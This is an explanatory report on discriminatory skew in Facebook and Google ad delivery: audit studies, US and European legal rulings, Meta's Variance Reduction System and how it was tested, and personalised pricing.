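A paired test can also miss the kind of skew that Lambrecht and Tucker found, because it isolates what the platform does with an advert's content. If the price of reaching women pushes both adverts towards men by the same amount, the auditor will find no difference between them.

### What the audits found

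Ali and colleagues ran real job and housing adverts on Facebook, with the platform set to look for clicks. The job adverts all had identical targeting, but in the most extreme cases, those for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Some housing adverts reached audiences that were over 72% Black, while others with the same targeting and budget reached audiences that were about 51% Black. The researchers stress that these figures describe their own adverts, not job or housing adverts in general.

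The jobs also differed from one another. More men than women may have the experience or the wish to work in lumber, and an employer could argue that a useful delivery system should take account of this. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) therefore paired jobs that needed the same qualifications but employed different proportions of men and women. Domino's and Instacart were both looking for delivery drivers, but most of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

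On Facebook, the advert from the employer with more women reached a larger share of women in all three pairs. The researchers ran the same test on LinkedIn and found no such skew. LinkedIn has different users and a different advertising system, so the comparison does not show what Facebook did to produce the skew, but it does suggest that a platform can deliver these adverts without the skew.

Imana and colleagues applied the idea to higher education in a 2024 study. Black students make up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have a history of targeting racial minorities, and some produce poor financial outcomes for their graduates. The researchers chose colleges that were not very selective and offered online, part-time degrees, so that the adverts in each pair would look like similar opportunities.

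| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

When the pictures and wording were neutral, Meta showed the for-profit colleges' adverts to relatively more Black users than the public colleges' adverts, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs. The skew grew when the researchers used pictures and wording like the colleges' own. They then tested adverts for three for-profit colleges that had faced legal action from the US Department of Education over predatory practices, and Meta also showed these to relatively more Black users than the public colleges' adverts.

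A Black user in Ruth's position, searching for an evening course, would therefore have been relatively more likely to see an advert for a college that might leave her in debt. The paired colleges differ in reputation, and people may recognise one name more readily than the other. To limit this problem, the researchers avoided elite colleges and used audiences in states unconnected to the colleges' locations.

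Evidence from outside the United States is less controlled but covers more countries. Global Witness, a campaign group, posted real job adverts on Facebook in Britain in 2021 without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advert for mechanics and 75% for pilots, while women made up 95% for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists. KVIA, an American television station, reports that the group found similar biases in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland and South Africa. In an October 2026 interview for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, the Dutch lawyer Berty Bannor said the investigators had taken real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Unlike the paired tests of 2021, these tests compared different occupations, so they do not rule out differences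 in qualifications as an explanation.

The 2019 and 2021 percentages for US job and housing adverts may no longer hold, because in 2023 Meta began using its Variance Reduction System to bring the audiences of US housing, job and credit adverts closer to the demographics of eligible users. The system did not cover education adverts when Imana and colleagues audited them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) adapts the paired-advert method to measure the system's effects, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) considers how to reduce skew when demographic data are missing.

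### Does the skew simply reflect people's interests?

Facebook usually defends its ad delivery by saying that it shows people what they are likely to want. Ali and colleagues quote its statement that "we try to show people the ads that are most pertinent to them", and Facebook gave Global Witness a similar explanation. By this reasoning, if fewer women want to be mechanics, showing a mechanic job advert mostly to men gives both the employer and the users what they want.

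Differences in interest cannot explain all of the skew. In the STEM experiment, women clicked more often than men but saw the advert less often. Interest also cannot explain the effect of the advertiser's budget, since the advert and the targeting stayed the same when the budget changed.

The transparent pictures show that Facebook's predictions caused the difference in delivery, rather than viewers' reactions to those particular adverts. This is only limited evidence against the defence, because the predictions may have been accurate for ordinary, visible pictures.

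The 2021 job audit makes the defence harder to sustain, because users' interests would have to differ between employers offering nearly the same work. They could differ, since people hear about jobs from friends, and a woman may know more drivers at Instacart than at Domino's. To settle the matter, someone would have to show both adverts to a random sample of eligible people and compare the click rates. Meta could do this, but outsiders cannot, because they have to buy their adverts through the delivery system they are trying to test.

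Even if the platform predicts each group's click rate perfectly, interested women can still miss the advert. At the click rates in the first example, 200 of 10,000 men and 160 of 10,000 women would click on it if everyone saw it. The all-or-nothing auction shows it to all the men, including the 9,800 who aren't interested, and to none of the 160 interested women. The average difference between the groups is small, and the platform can infer almost nothing from it about whether Ruth wants to be a bookkeeper. Better predictions for each individual would help these women, but only where the platform has enough data on them.

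What people click on also depends partly on which adverts they were shown in the past. For-profit colleges spent years recruiting Black students, so Black users are more likely to have dealt with such colleges or to resemble people who have. A system trained on this history may correctly predict that Black users will click on the colleges' adverts more often. The prediction would be accurate because of the earlier targeting, and the new adverts would extend the effects of that targeting to people the colleges had never contacted.

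### Who is legally answerable in the United States

A woman who was not shown the bookkeeping advert would struggle to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. A disparate impact claim is more promising because it does not require intent. She would have to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity, and the platform would then have to justify the practice. When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company responded that the department had "no evidence" that ad delivery caused discrimination, but audits can now provide some.

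The platforms' main defence has been Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Without it, a website could face a lawsuit over every defamatory comment a user posted. Meta argues that adverts are the advertisers' content and that showing them is publishing. Its critics reply that, although advertisers supply the adverts, the discrimination results from Meta's own choice of who sees them.

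In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court revived a discrimination claim that a trial court had dismissed. Samantha Liapes, a woman in her late forties, said she had missed adverts for life insurance because of her age and sex. She challenged both the tools that let insurers choose an audience by these traits and the delivery system that used them. The judges held that Section 230 did not protect Facebook, because on her account Facebook's own tools had helped make the adverts' distribution unlawful.

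Newspapers and broadcasters have always sold advertisers access to audiences of a particular age or sex, which is one reason the *Liapes* ruling alarmed its critics. Techdirt's *An Appeals Court Broke Media Advertising* (2023) called it "really terrible" and reported that the Copia Institute, a technology policy group, had asked California's Supreme Court to step in. The court left the ruling in place. The ruling rests on a state law that generally requires intentional discrimination, and on tools that used age and sex openly, so it gives less help to someone excluded through many small proxies.

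In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, filed in Washington, DC, in February 2025, a civil rights organisation alleges that Meta steers adverts for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and adverts for public colleges disproportionately to white users. Imana and colleagues had already measured this pattern. The lawsuit relies on both the District's Human Rights Act, which guarantees people equal enjoyment of services regardless of race, and its consumer protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive trade practices.

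Meta asked the court to throw the case out. In the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, dated 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams rejected every one of its arguments:

- **Discrimination.** The Equal Rights Center had identified a specific practice, the use of the delivery algorithm, and had plausibly linked it to a racial disparity. The judge held that this was enough for a disparate impact claim to proceed.
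- **Deception.** Meta tells users that it matches adverts to them by relevance and value. If it also steers adverts partly by race, as the lawsuit alleges, leaving this out could mislead people. The consumer law does not require proof that Meta meant to mislead anyone or that anyone believed it.
- **Section 230.** The lawsuit does not complain about anything the colleges wrote. The alleged harm comes from the steering, which is Meta's own conduct. It makes no difference that there would be nothing to steer if the colleges had not supplied the adverts.

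At this stage a judge must assume that the allegations are true, so the order does not establish that Meta discriminated. Meta objected that the lawsuit gave no facts about how many Black users in the District, if any, had received the adverts. The judge left this question for later. It may be hard to answer, because the published audit used three pairs of colleges and did not set out to measure what users in Washington saw. The judge also did not consider in the order whether Meta could justify a disparity, for instance by showing that relevance predictions serve a legitimate purpose that no less discriminatory system could achieve. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* still listed the case as ongoing in September 2025.

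Other courts have since drawn a similar line between a platform's design and its users' content, in cases about harm to children. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that the state's highest court let claims about Instagram's design go ahead in April 2026, because the alleged harm came from how the platform works and not from what people post on it. In August a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal in a lawsuit by many states. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that the court did not rule on the merits and held only that Meta must wait until the case ends to appeal. Both rulings weaken a defence that Meta would also use against claims about ad delivery, though neither case concerns discrimination.

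Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates discrimination at work, then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The department had reached the settlement that led to Meta's Variance Reduction System three years earlier.

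The retreat matters for people who cannot afford a lawsuit. Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022) describes a charge that a group of women truck drivers filed with the EEOC in December 2022, alleging that Meta routinely discriminates against women and older people when it decides who receives job adverts. An EEOC investigator can demand internal records that no outside auditor could obtain. If the agency will not pursue a complaint about an algorithm's effects, the complainants have to find their own lawyers and begin with much less evidence.

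The executive order did not change the underlying statutes, though. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies to housing. People can still sue under both laws, and under state and local ones. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying under the radar* argues that the Washington ruling is a model for using state law to protect civil rights. Its author used to work for the organisation leading the case. The model will work best where local law, like the District's, lets a public interest group sue on behalf of consumers without proving that anyone was misled.

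### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

European law has a close counterpart to disparate impact, called *indirect discrimination*. Two equality bodies have applied this concept to Facebook's job adverts, both after women's rights groups filed complaints that relied on Global Witness's tests. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled first, finding in an opinion of 18 February 2025 (summarised by MediaLaws) that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job adverts to Dutch users.

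The burden of proof was decisive. The complainants could not inspect Meta's algorithm, but their test results were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut. According to KVIA, the Institute concluded that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and said the company must revise it. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, note that the Dutch law behind the ruling is based on European equal treatment law, so the reasoning could apply in other member states.

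On 10 October 2025, France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, found that Facebook's system for displaying job adverts "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The watchdog gave Meta three months to introduce measures to make the display of job adverts non-discriminatory. A Meta spokesperson said the company disagreed and was considering its options.

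The French watchdog framed these measures as recommendations, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. The Dutch Institute's opinions are not legally binding either, so the women's groups will need a court order if Meta does not change its system voluntarily.

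## Correcting skewed ad delivery

The Dutch and French equality bodies want Meta to change how it delivers job adverts. In the United States, Meta had already changed how it delivers housing adverts, under a settlement with the Justice Department. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had accused the company in 2019 of breaking the Fair Housing Act. Meta chose to have a federal court decide the case, but settled before the court heard any evidence.

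The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) took effect on 27 June 2022. Meta denied wrongdoing, but agreed to keep the targeting limits and the public search of housing adverts that it had accepted in 2019, and to stop using Special Ad Audiences for those adverts. It also paid $115,054, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* gives as the maximum penalty under the Act at the time.

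Meta's main new obligation was to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which had to make the people who saw each housing advert more similar, in their mix of sex and estimated race, to the people eligible to see it. The Act also prohibits discrimination based on traits such as religion, disability and having children, but the system did not have to correct for these.

The settlement initially set no targets for the system and would have lapsed at the end of 2022 if the two sides had not agreed on them. They did agree, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, from January 2023, gives 27 June 2026 as the end of court oversight.

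### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta applies VRS to US adverts that advertisers declare to be about housing, jobs or credit, although the settlement covers only housing. The system works as follows:

1. Meta finds the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one advert of any kind in the past 30 days. It adds up all the adverts they saw and calculates each group's share of the total, the *eligible ratio*.
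2. Once the new advert is running, Meta calculates each group's share of its impressions, the *delivery ratio*.
3. Meta compares the two ratios to get the *variance*, which here has a different meaning from the usual one in statistics.
4. If the variance is too high, the system multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number above or below 1 when it enters the advert in an auction. It then measures the variance again and keeps adjusting.

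The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios, ignoring minus signs:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose a landlord's advert, like the college's advert in an earlier example, wins 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women. If there are as many auctions for men as for women, 60% of its impressions go to men and 40% to women. With an eligible ratio of 50% each, the variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|) = 0.1, or 10%. To remove the skew, the platform would have to move 10% of the impressions from men to women. Halving the sum avoids counting each of those impressions twice, once as a loss for men and once as a gain for women.

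In that example the advertiser bid $5 a click, and the platform predicted that 2% of men and 1.6% of women would click. Multiplying the bid by 1.25 for women would cancel the difference in predicted clicks. The advert would then win 60% of the auctions for each sex, and the variance would fall to zero.

Before it bids, the real system receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the variance, and uses past data to predict whether a higher or lower bid will reduce the variance. It does not look up the viewer's sex or race, which makes it harder to accuse Meta of disparate treatment, although a summary of someone's behaviour can easily act as a proxy for race. Advertisers never learn what the multiplier was or what it cost them.

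Meta takes each user's sex from their profile but keeps no record of their race. To measure racial variance, it uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and postcode to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Meta uses four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else) and assigns a person to a group if the probability is at least 50%.

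VRS does not have to succeed with every advert. The targets concern *coverage*, the percentage of housing adverts whose variance stays within 10% or 5% over a four-month period. An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checks the results. Meta proposed and pays the firm, and the Justice Department approved it. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for housing adverts with more than 1,000 impressions from May to August 2024:

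| Measure | Target coverage | Coverage achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance within 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance within 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance within 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance within 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. It had no data on individual users or impressions, so it tested Meta's method on an artificial dataset. Its report is therefore stronger evidence that Meta's arithmetic was right than that Meta counted the right people.

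### Testing VRS from outside

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, by Basileal Imana and three colleagues, reports the first independent test of VRS. The researchers needed to show the same advert with and without the system. Meta may reject a housing advert that its advertiser has not declared as one, so they used adverts for other things and switched VRS on by declaring them to be housing adverts.

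The experiment used six adverts, for a hair product, golf, two colleges, insurance and a financial service. Each ran for a day on a budget of $20, once with VRS and once without, to audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Testing each advert for race and for sex on three audiences gave 36 pairs of runs.

In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, VRS brought it below 5%. The tests are less informative about sex, because the variance was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs.

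The researchers could not see the eligible ratios Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the adverts with VRS. This method is partly circular, since it tends to place those adverts close to the baseline. But their estimate of 42% Black is close to the 43% they found among the voters Meta had matched to accounts, so the circularity probably made little difference.

The correction was much weaker for job and credit adverts, where Meta uses VRS voluntarily and has no legal target to meet. The researchers ran the hair product advert under each label. Its audience was 43% to 44% Black when it was declared as housing, 55% to 60% when it was declared as a job or credit advert, and 60% to 65% with no declaration. They tried this with only one advert, but the result suggests that an advert for Ruth's loan would get much less correction than one for a flat. An advert for her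 course would get none, because VRS does not cover education.

VRS also reduced the number of people the adverts reached for the same budget by 9.8% on average, and raised the cost per person reached by 12%. The two adverts in each pair targeted separate audiences so that they would not compete with each other, and rival advertisers may have bid differently for those audiences. This could distort the result for a single pair, but it is less likely to explain an average over 36 pairs.

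### What the targets allow

In the landlord's case, the system could also remove the variance by multiplying the bid for men by 0.8. The advert would then win 40% of the auctions for men, the same as for women. Out of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, 8,000 people would see it, compared with 10,000 before the correction and 12,000 if the system had raised the bid for women instead.

*Levelling down* means making groups more equal by worsening the outcome of the better-served group without helping the other. The settlement does not forbid it, and the researchers found signs of it in practice. They compared the hair product advert with and without VRS six times, three by race and three by sex. In four of the comparisons, VRS reduced the advert's reach in both groups. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number.

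Levelling down is clearly wasteful when an advert offers something to everyone who qualifies, such as a loan. It is less clearly wasteful when people compete for a single flat, because a woman who sees the advert has a better chance of getting the flat if fewer men see it, even if no additional women do. But if the correction reduces the number of viewers in both groups, some of the women it was meant to help never get to apply. The researchers recommend requiring that VRS not reduce an advert's total impressions and that Meta share the cost.

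They also object that the targets count impressions instead of people. An advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero against a 50/50 baseline, although it reached 100 men and only one woman. The obvious remedy is to compare how many people in each group saw the advert.

They also object that every advert above the minimum size counts equally towards coverage, however many impressions it has. Meta could therefore meet its targets by correcting small campaigns and leaving out the largest ones. The researchers estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 American political adverts from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The target for racial variance within 10% lets Meta miss 19% of adverts. If these were the largest adverts, they would account for 79% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were chosen at random.

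There is no evidence that Meta has selected adverts in this way, and housing adverts may vary less in size than political ones. Guidehouse could check, because Meta gives it the impressions and variance for each advert. The researchers suggest setting separate targets for large and small campaigns.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for lawyers and regulators, argues that the goal should also be independent of past ad delivery. VRS doesn't meet this requirement because its baseline gives more weight to people who saw more adverts. Suppose a city has equally many men and women, but in the past month the average man saw 60 adverts and the average woman 40. The eligible ratio is then 60% men, so a housing advert that goes 60% to men counts as balanced. If the platform has shown women fewer adverts, the baseline carries that difference into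 the new target. Meta does have a reason for the weighting, since more active users have more chances to see any given advert.

### Splitting the budget

An advertiser could also run a separate campaign for each group and decide how much to spend on each. Suppose it costs $10 to show an advert to 1,000 men and $15 to show it to 1,000 women. Splitting $100 equally would show the advert to 5,000 men and about 3,300 women. Spending $40 on men and $60 on women would show it to 4,000 of each. The advertiser therefore has to know each group's price and keep adjusting the split as prices change.

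*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* compares VRS with splitting an ad budget equally among demographic groups. In each of 36 trials, the researchers divided $20 equally among campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a single $20 campaign with VRS alongside them. In the great majority of trials, the split campaigns reached more people in every group than the VRS campaign, at a lower cost per person. VRS is therefore an unnecessarily expensive way to reach a balanced audience, at least for small campaigns like these.

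However, landlords and employers cannot use this method on Meta. Meta's *Special Ad Categories* policy still forbids advertisers to select a gender for housing, job or finance adverts, and most advertisers don't know the race of their audience. Meta could split the budget for them, using the estimates of race it uses for VRS.

*Into the Unknown*, by Isabel Corpus and Allison Koenecke, describes a test of budget splitting in a real campaign. A state government was using Google Search ads to promote advice and grants for small businesses, and wanted to reach men and women equally. It ran two versions of the campaign, one set to maximise clicks and the other to maximise conversions, which here meant further clicks on useful parts of the website. Over 31 weeks, the version set to maximise clicks consistently reached more men. Men also clicked on it more often, which may be the reason.

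Google labels each user male, female or unknown, and does not let advertisers target the unknown group separately. A campaign split between men and women would therefore leave out everyone Google could not label, and earlier research suggests that these people are more likely to be poor or non-binary. To include them, Corpus and Koenecke ran one campaign for men and another for women, and alternated which one also targeted unknown users. They spent half the budget on each sex for six weeks.

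The table shows men's share of the users whose sex Google had labelled. The researchers estimated the effect of the split without unknown users from the campaigns that targeted only one sex, rather than testing it in a separate experiment.

| Targeting | Spending, clicks version | Impressions, clicks version | Impressions, conversions version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 56.3% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
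| Men and women separately | 49.9% | 52.2% | 52.6% |
| One sex plus unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% | 49.4% |

Splitting by sex alone equalised the spending but not the impressions, because women cost more to reach. In the conversions version, it turned a slight skew towards women into one towards men. Including the unknown users narrowed the price gap between men and women but barely changed the skew in the clicks version. The fall from 55.0% to 54.7% could easily be due to chance.

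The two studies' findings on cost would both hold if splitting cost more than an uncorrected campaign but less than VRS. In Corpus and Koenecke's campaign, each impression cost more with splitting than without it. Targeting men and women separately cost the most, and including unknown users brought the cost down to between the two. Imana and colleagues found splitting cheaper than VRS but did not compare its cost with that of an uncorrected campaign.

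That ranking is plausible but unproven, because neither study tested all three options on the same platform. Corpus and Koenecke ran their split campaigns in January and February and the original ones from April to November, so seasonal price changes may explain part of the increase.

### Building fairness into the auction

VRS can correct a skew only after detecting it, and in the tests it took a few hours to have an effect. In 2019 the computer scientists Elisa Celis, Anay Mehrotra and Nisheeth Vishnoi proposed an auction that limits skew from the start. The platform would look for the most profitable way to allocate its slots among the allocations that give each advertiser's audience an acceptable mix of groups.

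A limit like this can reduce clicks even if the platform predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. Suppose an advertiser can afford 10,000 impressions, and 2% of men and 1.6% of women would click. Showing the advert only to men would produce 200 clicks. Showing it to 5,000 men and 5,000 women would produce 180 (100 + 80), which is 10% fewer. Other researchers have found that fairness constraints can discourage advertisers from taking part. If landlords or employers moved their adverts elsewhere, the platform's audiences would be balanced but would see fewer homes or jobs advertised.

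It isn't enough for each advertiser to behave fairly, because a system made of fair parts can be unfair as a whole, as Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento showed in *Fairness Under Composition* (2019). For example, an employer might bid the same amount for every qualified adult, while a nappy company bids more for new parents, who need nappies. An audit of either company's bids alone would find nothing unfair. But the nappy company would outbid the employer for many new parents, who would then see fewer job adverts than equally qualified people without babies.

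Dwork and Ilvento also considered how to build a fair system from parts that seem unfair, for example by splitting an advertising budget among several campaigns. A campaign aimed only at white men looks discriminatory, but it can be one of four that together reach everyone. A ban on selecting a gender applies to each campaign separately, so it blocks the balanced set along with the discriminatory campaign. Regulators could allow such sets by judging the combined audience instead, but they would need reliable data on who was in it.

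### Measuring bias without exposing people

Calculating a racial skew requires knowing, or at least estimating, the race of the people who saw an advert. This is some of the most dangerous information a company can hold, and many people would rather Meta did not have it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids companies to process data that reveal race, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. But a system can still select people by race after the data are deleted, as happened with Special Ad Audiences, and the selection would then be harder to detect.

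Meta's compromise is to estimate race with BISG, use the estimates only in aggregate, and add random noise to the totals. The noise follows a method called *differential privacy*, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from published totals. The noise affects small groups most. If it can add or remove up to ten impressions, a group with 200 impressions could appear to have between 190 and 210, and a group with 15 could appear to have between 5 and 25.

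The noise can also affect whether Meta appears to meet its targets. When the noise pushes a group's count below zero, Meta records zero. Guidehouse found that this may lower the measured variance of adverts with few impressions, and so raise coverage. It also found that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold for assigning race. Guidehouse judged Meta's choices reasonable and concluded that they did not change its verdict for that period.

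Imana and colleagues object that BISG is a public method, so anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can already make the same estimate, and that Meta has not clearly explained what attack the noise is meant to prevent. If an outside test disagrees with Meta's figures, the company can blame the noise. Outsiders cannot easily check that explanation, because Meta's public documents on VRS do not state how much noise it adds.

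A list of estimated races linked to people's accounts would be much easier to misuse than a public formula, so the case for privacy is stronger than this objection suggests. That risk justifies keeping the list away from outsiders, but it doesn't necessarily justify adding noise to totals that go to a reviewer bound by confidentiality. Imana and colleagues suggest giving auditors protected access to Meta's internal data, such as the scores that decide its auctions. Future settlements could also require someone to certify that the company had applied the noise correctly.

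Google's unknown users pose a different problem, because when Google has too little information to guess a person's sex, that person is also left out of the measurement of skew. Corpus and Koenecke simulated how much this could affect the estimates. The estimates hardly changed if the unknown users had roughly the same mix of men and women as the others, but the skew towards men was larger if 58% of them were men, which is one marketing company's estimate for Google's users. The researchers suggest that platforms should show people how they have been labelled and let them correct mistakes. This would improve the data, but it would also require people to tell the platform more about themselves.

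### After court oversight

Court oversight of Meta was due to end on 27 June 2026, and the settlement did not require the company to run VRS after that date. The Justice Department's web pages on the case mention neither an extension nor an early end, but they are out of date. In January 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* was still dated January 2025. The department's case page lists no reviewer's report after the fifth, from October 2024, although reports were due every four months.

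At least some of Meta's rules for advertisers outlasted the settlement. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded on 30 August that Meta's help pages still included instructions for choosing a special category. But the categories restrict targeting and have existed since 2019, so their continued use does not show that Meta still corrects delivery. No public source confirms whether Meta still runs VRS.

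The government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations expired when the settlement did. The government could bring a new case over the company's later conduct, but the Justice Department's retreat from disparate impact makes this unlikely for now. Outsiders can still test the system. The 36 pairs of adverts in the 2025 evaluation had a combined budget of $1,440, and anyone with an advertising account and a suitable list of voters could run them again. If declaring an advert to be about housing no longer changed the racial make-up of its audience, it would probably mean that Meta had switched VRS off.

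## Personalised prices and discounts

Ad delivery determines whether Ruth hears about an offer, and a seller can also use her profile to decide how much she will pay. *Personalised pricing* means using data about a person to set that person's price or discount. Critics and many lawmakers call it surveillance pricing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, describes it as setting prices according to what a company believes each consumer is willing to spend.

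### From profile to price

A seller can only estimate the most that Ruth would pay, using what similar people did when they saw different prices. Suppose a shop sells bookkeeping software that costs nothing to copy. It quotes visitors $40 or $60 at random, records who buys, and sorts the results by what it knows about each visitor. Half the visitors, like Ruth, have recently read about bookkeeping courses.

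| Price | Course-seekers who buy | Revenue per course-seeker | Other visitors who buy | Revenue per other visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 55% | $22 | 50% | $20 |
| $60 | 50% | $30 | 15% | $9 |

If the shop has to choose one price, it earns more at $40, an average of $21 per visitor, than at $60, which averages $19.50. If the shop can tell the two groups apart, it earns most by charging course-seekers $60 and everyone else $40. Ruth then pays $20 more than she would have under a single price. A real system does the same calculation with more prices and many more details about each visitor.

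The shop could quote Ruth $60. It could also list the software at $60 for everyone and email a $20 discount code to the other visitors, which leads to the same payments and is less likely to annoy anyone. Or it could charge everyone the same prices but change the order of its products, so that Ruth sees a $60 deluxe edition first and has to scroll down to find the $40 one. The FTC's January 2025 findings on surveillance pricing include a hypothetical example of this last method, in which a shop identifies someone as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of their search results.

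Two customers can see different prices even when a seller doesn't personalise them. An airline that raises a fare for everyone as the plane fills up is using *dynamic pricing*, which the law firm Paul, Weiss defines as adjusting prices to demand, supply and other factors not tied to a particular person. A seller may also test prices by assigning them to customers at random, as the software shop did before it began to personalise. The seller can later use the results to train a model that sets prices based on customers' profiles.

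Investigators need more than two screenshots to prove personalised pricing. They have to compare the prices shown to different shoppers at the same moment, to rule out dynamic pricing, and repeat the comparison often enough to show that the differences follow some fact about the shoppers. Legal terms add to the confusion, since Maryland's 2026 law uses "dynamic pricing" to mean personalised pricing.

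### Who pays more and who gets in

Suppose Ana would pay up to $10 for a product and Ben up to $6, and supplying it costs nothing. A seller who charges everyone the same price would choose $6, because selling to both brings in $12, while a price of $10 would bring in only $10 from Ana. Ana then pays $4 less than the most she would have paid. With personalised prices, Ana pays $10 and Ben still pays $6. The seller's revenue rises to $16, and the extra $4 comes from Ana.

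Now suppose Ben would pay only $4. A single price of $4 would bring in $8, less than the $10 from selling to Ana alone, so the seller charges $10 and Ben doesn't buy. Personalisation lets the seller charge Ana $10 and Ben $4. The seller then earns $14, Ben gets the product, and Ana pays the same as before.

Ben gains less than it seems, though. A seller that knew his limit exactly would charge him the full $4 the product is worth to him, leaving him no better off. He gains only if the seller guesses too low. If it offers him the product for $3, for example, he gains $1. If it guesses that his limit is $5, he goes without again.

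If Ben is poorer than Ana, accurate personalisation doesn't hurt him in either example and gets him the product in one. But what people will pay depends on their needs and alternatives as well as their income. Ana may be the poorer one, willing to pay $10 because she has no car and can't get to a cheaper shop. She then pays $4 more with personalisation in the first example and gains nothing from it in the second.

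Willkie's *FTC seeks public comment on its proposed policy on personalized pricing* (2026) describes hypothetical customers from an FTC proposal who are in Ana's position: one who cannot easily leave home, one travelling to a funeral, and one who wants a ride but does not have a rival company's app. Any of them could accept a high price without being rich.

Competition can limit the harm. If Ana knows of another seller that offers the product for $7 and can buy from it, she will not pay more than $7, and personalisation in the first example costs her $1 instead of $4.

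### What experiments and investigations have found

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), by the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, measured these effects at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website. The site quoted new business customers randomly chosen prices between $19 and $399 a month, when its usual price was $99. Dubé and Misra used the responses to train a model that predicted demand from what customers had told the site about themselves, then tested the model's prices on new customers.

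Charging everyone the most profitable single price would have raised profits by 55% compared with the usual price, and personalised prices would have added another 19%. More than 60% of customers were better off under personalised prices than under that single price, but customers as a whole were worse off because the others lost more in total than this majority gained.

The customers were companies looking for staff, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether poor households would gain or lose. The best single price was also well above the $99 ZipRecruiter used to charge, so a customer who gained relative to that price could still have paid more than $99.

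Evidence on ordinary shoppers is much weaker. In July 2024 the FTC demanded information from eight companies that sell pricing tools to other businesses. In January 2025 it published preliminary findings that grocers, clothing companies and others used such firms to help individualise online prices. The data included shoppers' locations, their browsing histories and how long they left items in their virtual carts (Durbin, 2026, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal*). The findings show that businesses use these tools, but not how many shoppers paid more, how many paid less, or by how much.

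Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from the publication because he considered its conclusions premature. He now chairs the agency and has said it should have asked the sellers directly. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Delta, Walmart, Uber and Instacart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices.

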